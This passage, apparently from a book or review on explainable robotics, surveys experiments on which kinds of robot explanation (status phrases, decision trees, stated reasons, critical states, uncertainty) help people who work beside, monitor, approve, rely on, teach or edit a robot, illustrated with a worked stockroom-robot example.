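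One way to check a claimed goal is to test it against the agent's behaviour. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) define a desire by the situations in which an agent could fulfil it and the action that would do so, then count how often the agent takes that action when it has the chance. In *Overcooked*, an agent that wants to serve soup should hand it over whenever it is at the serving counter holding soup. In one kitchen, an agent that often put onions in the pot never did this, although someone who had seen it cooking would naturally have assumed that it wanted to serve the soup.

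An agent can rarely fulfil a desire immediately, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also calculate the probability that it will eventually do so from each state. They attribute an intention to the agent only if this probability is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means that fewer of the attributed intentions are wrong, but the explanations cover less of the agent's behaviour.

This check can expose a false goal, but passing it doesn't prove that a goal is true. The stockroom robot takes corridor A whenever it is free, so a "desire to use corridor A" would pass. But the robot uses A only because it is quick. If the manager put down ramps that made the trip through A take four minutes, a robot that planned with the new times would switch to B.

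A stronger check is an *intervention test*. We change the factor that the explanation gives as the reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the robot's choice changes as the explanation implies. We then keep that factor the same and change the rival reason. Here is the test for the robot waiting at corridor A.

| Change | If it waits out of politeness | If it waits because of its battery |
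|---|---|---|
| charge the battery, leave the person in the corridor | still waits | goes round |
| keep the battery low, replace the person with a fallen box | goes round | still waits |

Ordinary records might never show whether the robot waited because of the person or because of its low battery, since the battery could have been low every time it waited for someone. Researchers used the same logic when they altered robots' written plans to find out whether the text affected the movement.

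The test has to match the kind of reason. A reason may explain how the robot came to have its policy even though the robot doesn't use that reason when it acts. Suppose the designers calculated the four-row table once, and the robot looks up its action there. It goes round a blockage because waiting was slower on average when they did the calculation, but it doesn't compare the two options itself, so it will keep going round even if trolleys later stop for only a few seconds.

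To test a reason of this kind, the designers must change the score or the facts and recalculate the policy. For example, if they reduce the penalty for a dead battery from 100 points to 15, a low-battery detour loses 4.5 points on average instead of 13, which is less than the 5 for waiting. The new table should then have the robot go round, and if it does, the penalty was the reason for that row. But to predict what the robot will do tomorrow, the co-worker also needs to know whether anyone will recalculate the table.

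## Experiments on which explanation helps with which task

A true explanation is useful to a busy person only if it changes what she does and the change is worth more to her than the time she spends on the explanation. Whether it meets these conditions depends on her job. Researchers have tested explanations on people who work beside a robot, monitor it, decide when to rely on it, or correct it.

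### Working alongside the robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house with a simulated robot in the computer game Minecraft. The house needed 89 pieces, including planks, stone blocks, doors and stairs. The robot could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. The robot left its spare materials in a shared chest. The person couldn't send the robot messages, but she could see its view of the world on her screen.

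The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as two decision trees with four end points each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to pick the robot's next action, such as chopping birch wood. The second tree had five versions for different stages of building the house.

Before measuring teamwork, Paleja and colleagues tested what people learn from different explanations. Forty-eight people each watched three games of about ten minutes. One game came with no explanation, one with a status explanation (a short phrase for what the robot was doing), and one with the full decision tree, with the branch in use highlighted. Every two minutes the game stopped and the viewers answered multiple-choice questions. The paper's supplement lists the questions.

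| What the question tested | Example | Did the explanations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | no |
| Comprehension | Does the robot take into account whether the person is crafting? | yes, the tree more than the status phrase |
| Prediction | What will the robot do next if the person repeats her current action? | the tree did, the status phrase did not clearly help |

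Some of the prediction questions required more than naming the robot's next step. One asked what the person could do to make the robot chop wood when the chest already held ten pieces. Answering it requires knowing how the robot's choice depends on what the person is doing. The tree shows this, but the status phrase "chopping birch wood" doesn't. Even so, Paleja and colleagues report only that people predicted significantly better with the tree than with no explanation. They don't report that the tree beat the status phrase at prediction.

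They then had 30 other people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, play the game themselves. Each built the house alone, and then three times with the robot, once with each kind of display. The researchers told them that these were three different robots, but all three followed the same policy. The researchers divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how long they took to build the house alone.

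Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no advantage over no explanation. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one, but this comparison combines both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show which slowed them more. Experts were also slower when the display showed both of the robot's trees than when it showed only the one that chose its actions.

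The tree that helped viewers predict the robot didn't make builders any faster, possibly because the builders never learned to predict it. They had a house to finish and may hardly have looked at the tree, while the viewers had nothing else to do. The researchers measured prediction and speed separately because stopping a game to ask questions disrupts the work, so we don't know how well the builders could predict the robot.

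The builders may also have had little use for a prediction. The robot's job was to fill the chest, and a builder could check its contents by opening it. A better prediction can't improve her choice if she would lay the same planks next whether the robot was chopping wood or mining stone.

### The cost of attention

A third possibility is that reading the tree took more time than it saved. Suppose an explanation takes c seconds to read, prevents a mistake with probability q, and saves g seconds when it does. It is worth reading if

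q × g > c.

Suppose the stockroom worker loses a minute whenever she misjudges what the robot will do. The display could prevent a mistake on one box in five for a new worker and one box in 20 for an experienced worker. A status phrase takes five seconds to read and a decision tree takes 15. If both explanations prevent the same mistakes, the average effect on time per box is as follows.

| | New worker | Experienced worker |
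|---|---|---|
| Status phrase | saves 7 seconds | loses 2 seconds |
| Decision tree | loses 3 seconds | loses 12 seconds |

These invented figures roughly reproduce the results from Minecraft. A tree contains more information than a phrase, so it might prevent more mistakes. But it would have to prevent a mistake with more than 37% of the boxes to be better than the phrase for the new worker.

Paleja and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They had tuned the robot to be cooperative, so it probably behaved much as an experienced player would expect, and the experts gained little from reading about it. However, the evidence for overload comes only from the building times. Participants' answers about how demanding the work had been did not differ clearly between the displays.

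The attention an explanation takes is mainly a drawback when people have to read it while they work. A worker can learn the stockroom table in two minutes before her first shift, then use it for thousands of boxes. The Minecraft players learned how to read a decision tree in advance, but they saw the robot's own trees only during the game, and the tree that chose its actions changed several times. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well they would have worked with a policy they already knew.

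Seeing the robot's tree didn't speed people up, but they rated the robot as more intelligent and a better partner than when they had no explanation. Such ratings, like the preference survey described earlier, don't show whether an explanation helps people work.

These results are also fragile, because the researchers divided people into novices and experts after finding two clusters in their building times, and neither group had more than 17 people. A policy a robot has learned for itself would usually need a much larger tree than the ones in this experiment, and that tree would take longer to read.

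The experiment also didn't compare a plan with a policy, because no player saw a list of the robot's next few actions. A status phrase gives less information than that. In *Overcooked*, arrows showing a partner's next three actions raised scores, but messages about its current subtask did not.

### Monitoring

Someone who monitors a machine has to notice when to step in and be ready to do so. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) studied this with 64 students in a driving simulator. The car braked by itself when something appeared in the road, and the students did everything else, including the steering. One group heard "Car is braking", a second heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard no message.

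Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, while those who also heard the reason did so 1.1 times. Drivers who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", ran over the edge less often than those who heard only "Car is braking", but about as often as those who heard no message.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the bare announcement led drivers to think the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to the steering. The study didn't measure this directly. It compared six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only road-edge errors differed significantly. If the six were unrelated and the messages had no effect, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6%.

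The drivers felt best when they heard only the reason and worst when they heard both parts of the message, though the group that heard both drove most safely. Koo and colleagues think two pieces of information were too much to take in at once.

"Obstacle ahead" explains why the car is braking, but it also warns the driver about something she may have to steer around. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Another experiment could play the same warning in a car that never brakes by itself. If drivers improved just as much, the benefit would come from information about the road, not from understanding the car.

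A reason can also replace an announcement if the person already knows the rule. The students knew that the car would brake for safety, so they could infer from "Obstacle ahead" that it was about to brake. Similarly, a stockroom worker who knows the robot's policy and has seen that its battery is high can infer from "Corridor A is occupied" that it will take corridor B.

People who monitor robots often have other work to do. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map for about a minute, and press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Half also heard that the robot was "programmed to avoid the comets." If knowing this rule let them watch the robot less, it should have improved their Snake play.

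Over three trials with different maps, knowing the rule had no overall effect on how well people played. In the first two trials, people who knew it seemed to press more keys and lose fewer games, but by the third trial the groups were about equal. The difference between the groups changed by a statistically significant amount across trials, but it was not significant within any single trial. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the maps themselves might have caused the change. If the effect is real, knowing the rule frees some attention while a robot is new, but people soon learn as much by watching.

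Knowing the rule may also have helped people judge whether the robot was faulty. In two of the three trials, the researchers had the robot enter a forbidden square. People who knew the rule then rated the robot as clearly more faulty than people did after a trial without errors. Those who didn't know the rule gave ratings in between. Someone monitoring a robot can't tell a fault from a normal movement without knowing what the robot should do. But the groups were equally quick to report the errors, because everyone knew which squares to watch for.

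### Approving a proposed plan

Some supervisors see a robot's plan before the robot starts and have to decide whether to accept it. They already know the plan, so an experiment on them can show whether being told the reasons for it helps them decide.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants commanded a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of display detail, and the more detailed displays added the agent's reasons and projected outcomes. At each level, the agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted it would have been correct in about 63% of missions.

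People made better decisions and trusted the agent more as the display became more detailed. Their response times and reported workload did not increase. This differs from the results in Minecraft, perhaps because the extra information here was about the decision people had to make. In Minecraft, reading the tree took time away from building.

Reasons would help here because a person needs to know what a planner took into account to find out whether it has overlooked something, and a list of actions doesn't include that. For example, the stockroom robot might propose to take corridor B when the worker knows that a cleaner has just mopped the floor there. If the robot gives only its plan, she may assume that it has allowed for the wet floor, but if it adds "because A is blocked and B is clear", she can see that it hasn't.

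*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review of research on how much systems should reveal to their operators, also concludes that people perform better when a system presents proposals and gives its reasons. It reports that the benefit varies with the task, the kind of system, and how well the display combines the reasons with the other information the operator has to look at. Most of this research concerns software that advises an operator, so the findings may not apply to a robot that moves around beside a person.

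### Deciding when to rely on the robot

A person who checks everything a robot does might as well do the job herself, but if she checks nothing, she will miss its mistakes. To decide what to check, she needs to know where mistakes are likely and where they would be serious.

A *critical state* is one in which the choice of action matters a great deal. In the stockroom, these are the two low-battery states, which HIGHLIGHTS would also pick for its clips. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia, Abbeel and Dragan (2018) showed people the states that a robot's own policy treats as critical. In their user studies, this helped people make better-informed decisions about whether to use the policy and when to take control from it.

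A list of critical states can reveal a fault that hasn't yet caused trouble. Suppose a second stockroom robot has wrongly learned that its battery never dies. It estimates that a needless detour loses 2 points whether the battery is high or low, so neither of the low-battery states appears on its list. A worker who knows that a dead battery is serious can notice that these states are missing, and can take over whenever the battery is low.

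She still has to know which states should be on the list. She also needs to see what the robot does in them, because a robot may correctly treat a state as critical and still choose badly there. But this is much less to learn than the whole policy. In a building with thousands of states, she might need to look at only a dozen. The robot's plan wouldn't help, because it leaves out the scores of the actions the robot rejected.

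Mistakes can also come from poor information about the surroundings. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, used a simulated scouting mission in which a robot checked buildings for danger and a person decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The robot's sensors could be wrong, and a program generated explanations from the robot's model of its uncertain surroundings. The explanations improved people's trust and the team's performance, and the effect depended on what they contained.

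A small calculation shows how a statement of uncertainty can help even if the robot's information gets no better. Before taking a wide load into corridor B, the stockroom worker asks the robot whether the corridor is clear. She loses five minutes if the robot is wrong, and looking for herself takes one minute. Relying on the robot saves her time on average if it is right more than 80% of the time.

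Suppose that when the robot reports that the corridor is clear, it is right 80% of the time. She then loses a minute on average whether she trusts every report or checks every one. Now suppose the robot also states how sure it is of each report, and that half of its reports are 99% reliable and the other half only 61%. She can trust the first half, losing three seconds on average, and check the rest, which cuts her overall average loss to about 32 seconds. To do this, she needs to know only how far to trust each report, not how the robot chooses its corridor.

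A robot's good record can lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. People relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability. When their trust came from transparency (seeing how the swarm reached its decisions), they more often overruled it when it was wrong.

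### Correcting the robot

To find out what needs correcting in a robot, a person could watch what it does, or the robot could name the part of the task it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* compares the two in an experiment with 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug to the edge of a table. The arm had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from a laptop, and stay away from people. Participants knew all four goals, but the demonstrations the robot had already learned from contained too little information about one of them.

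Each person taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it said which goal it was uncertain about, such as how to handle its distance to the laptop. The researchers then retrained the robot and measured how well its new choices met the four goals. On their scale, the worst and best available movements were one point apart.

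| Before the demonstration, the robot | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| only asked | −0.018 |
| showed its movement | −0.016 |
| named the goal | +0.021 |

The changes were small, but naming the goal was significantly better than the other two. Much of its advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a goal, its learning program gave extra weight to what the new demonstrations showed about it. In the other conditions, the program had no information about what the person was trying to show, so it treated all four goals alike. When the researchers applied the extra weighting in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Without that weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the goal.

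The explanation therefore seems to have worked largely because the person and the learning program then focused on the same thing. After the robot named a goal, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising it in their demonstrations, which became less consistent about the other three goals. After watching the robot's movement, they often picked the wrong goal to correct.

Participants were still unsure how to respond when the robot named a goal. When it said it was uncertain about the laptop, some showed it a comfortable working distance and others moved the arm as far away as they could. "I don't know how close I may go to the laptop" might have been clearer. Some participants found it easier to correct a movement they had seen than to respond to a named goal. Five preferred seeing the movement, five preferred hearing the goal, and two preferred a bare request. Workload ratings didn't differ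 significantly.

The researchers also made sure the robot always named the right goal, because naming the wrong one would have drawn people's attention away from the robot's real weakness.

### Editing the policy

A person could also change the robot's rule directly. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overcooked* in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, after first showing why someone might want to. In one kitchen, it is sensible to pass ingredients across a counter in the middle, but when a person tried this with an existing learned partner, the partner froze for about 80% of the remaining game. Its usual plan was for both players to carry their own ingredients round the counter. A person who knew only that plan could not have predicted the freeze, because passing ingredients across the counter led to situations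 that plan did not cover.

Fifty people then played in five groups of ten. Each person played four games in each of two kitchens. In four of the groups, the artificial partner started with the same decision tree for each kitchen.

| Partner's policy | Could the person see it? | Could it change between games? |
|---|---|---|
| decision tree that the person edited | yes | yes |
| decision tree that a program retrained | yes | yes |
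| fixed decision tree | yes | no |
| the same fixed tree, hidden | no | no |
| neural network | no | no |

People in the first group could add or remove questions in the tree, change the actions at its end points, and adjust how likely each action was. They could take as long as they liked between games.

In one kitchen, players could work separately or earn more by making soups together from mixed ingredients. People who edited the tree in this kitchen had higher best scores than people who could only look at it, who did no measurably better than people who couldn't see it. In the other kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass things to each other. Editing made no clear difference there, and people with the neural network scored higher than all four other groups.

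The neural network played the cooking game better than the tree to begin with, so its success doesn't show that people are better off not understanding their partners. In simulated games with the partners they had trained with, the network scored about 403 and the tree 315 in the kitchen with the barrier. In the other kitchen, the network scored 295 and the tree 171. Comparing the groups that started with the same tree gives a fairer test of what people gain by seeing or editing a policy.

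These trees had only two or three end points before anyone edited them, so a player could probably learn most of the policy by watching. That may be why the display added so little. An end point could also give several actions with different probabilities, so even someone who had memorised the tree couldn't always tell what the partner would do next.

Editing also takes some skill. In the kitchen where editing helped, people who were already familiar with decision trees improved more over the four games. People rated the system's usability at 58 out of 100 on average, but the ratings varied widely. Even the best groups in that kitchen stayed well below the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs scored by sharing ingredients. Paleja and colleagues conclude that designers need better ways to produce policies people can read and better tools for changing them.

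The following table gives the knowledge that each job seems to require, and how well the experiments support this.

| What the person does | What she needs to know | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps out of the robot's way | its next few actions | Fairly good. Displayed forecasts raised scores in four of five game kitchens. |
| Does a separate part of a shared job | its current action if she is new to the work, perhaps nothing more if she is experienced | Weak. One study of 30 people, divided into groups after the researchers had seen their building times. |
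| Monitors the robot | what it is reacting to, and what would count as a fault | Weak. One of six driving measures differed, and a rule had at most a brief effect on a second task. |
| Approves or rejects its plan | its reasons and the results it expects | Moderate. An experiment and a systematic review agree, mostly for software that gives advice. |
| Decides when to rely on it or take over | where a wrong choice would be costly, and how sure the robot is | Moderate. Several experiments agree, mainly in simulation. |
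| Teaches it by demonstration | which goal it has misunderstood | Weak. Twelve people, and the advantage depended on how the robot weighted their demonstrations. |
| Edits its rule | the rule itself, and how to change it | Weak. Ten people edited and ten only looked, with a benefit in one of two kitchens. |
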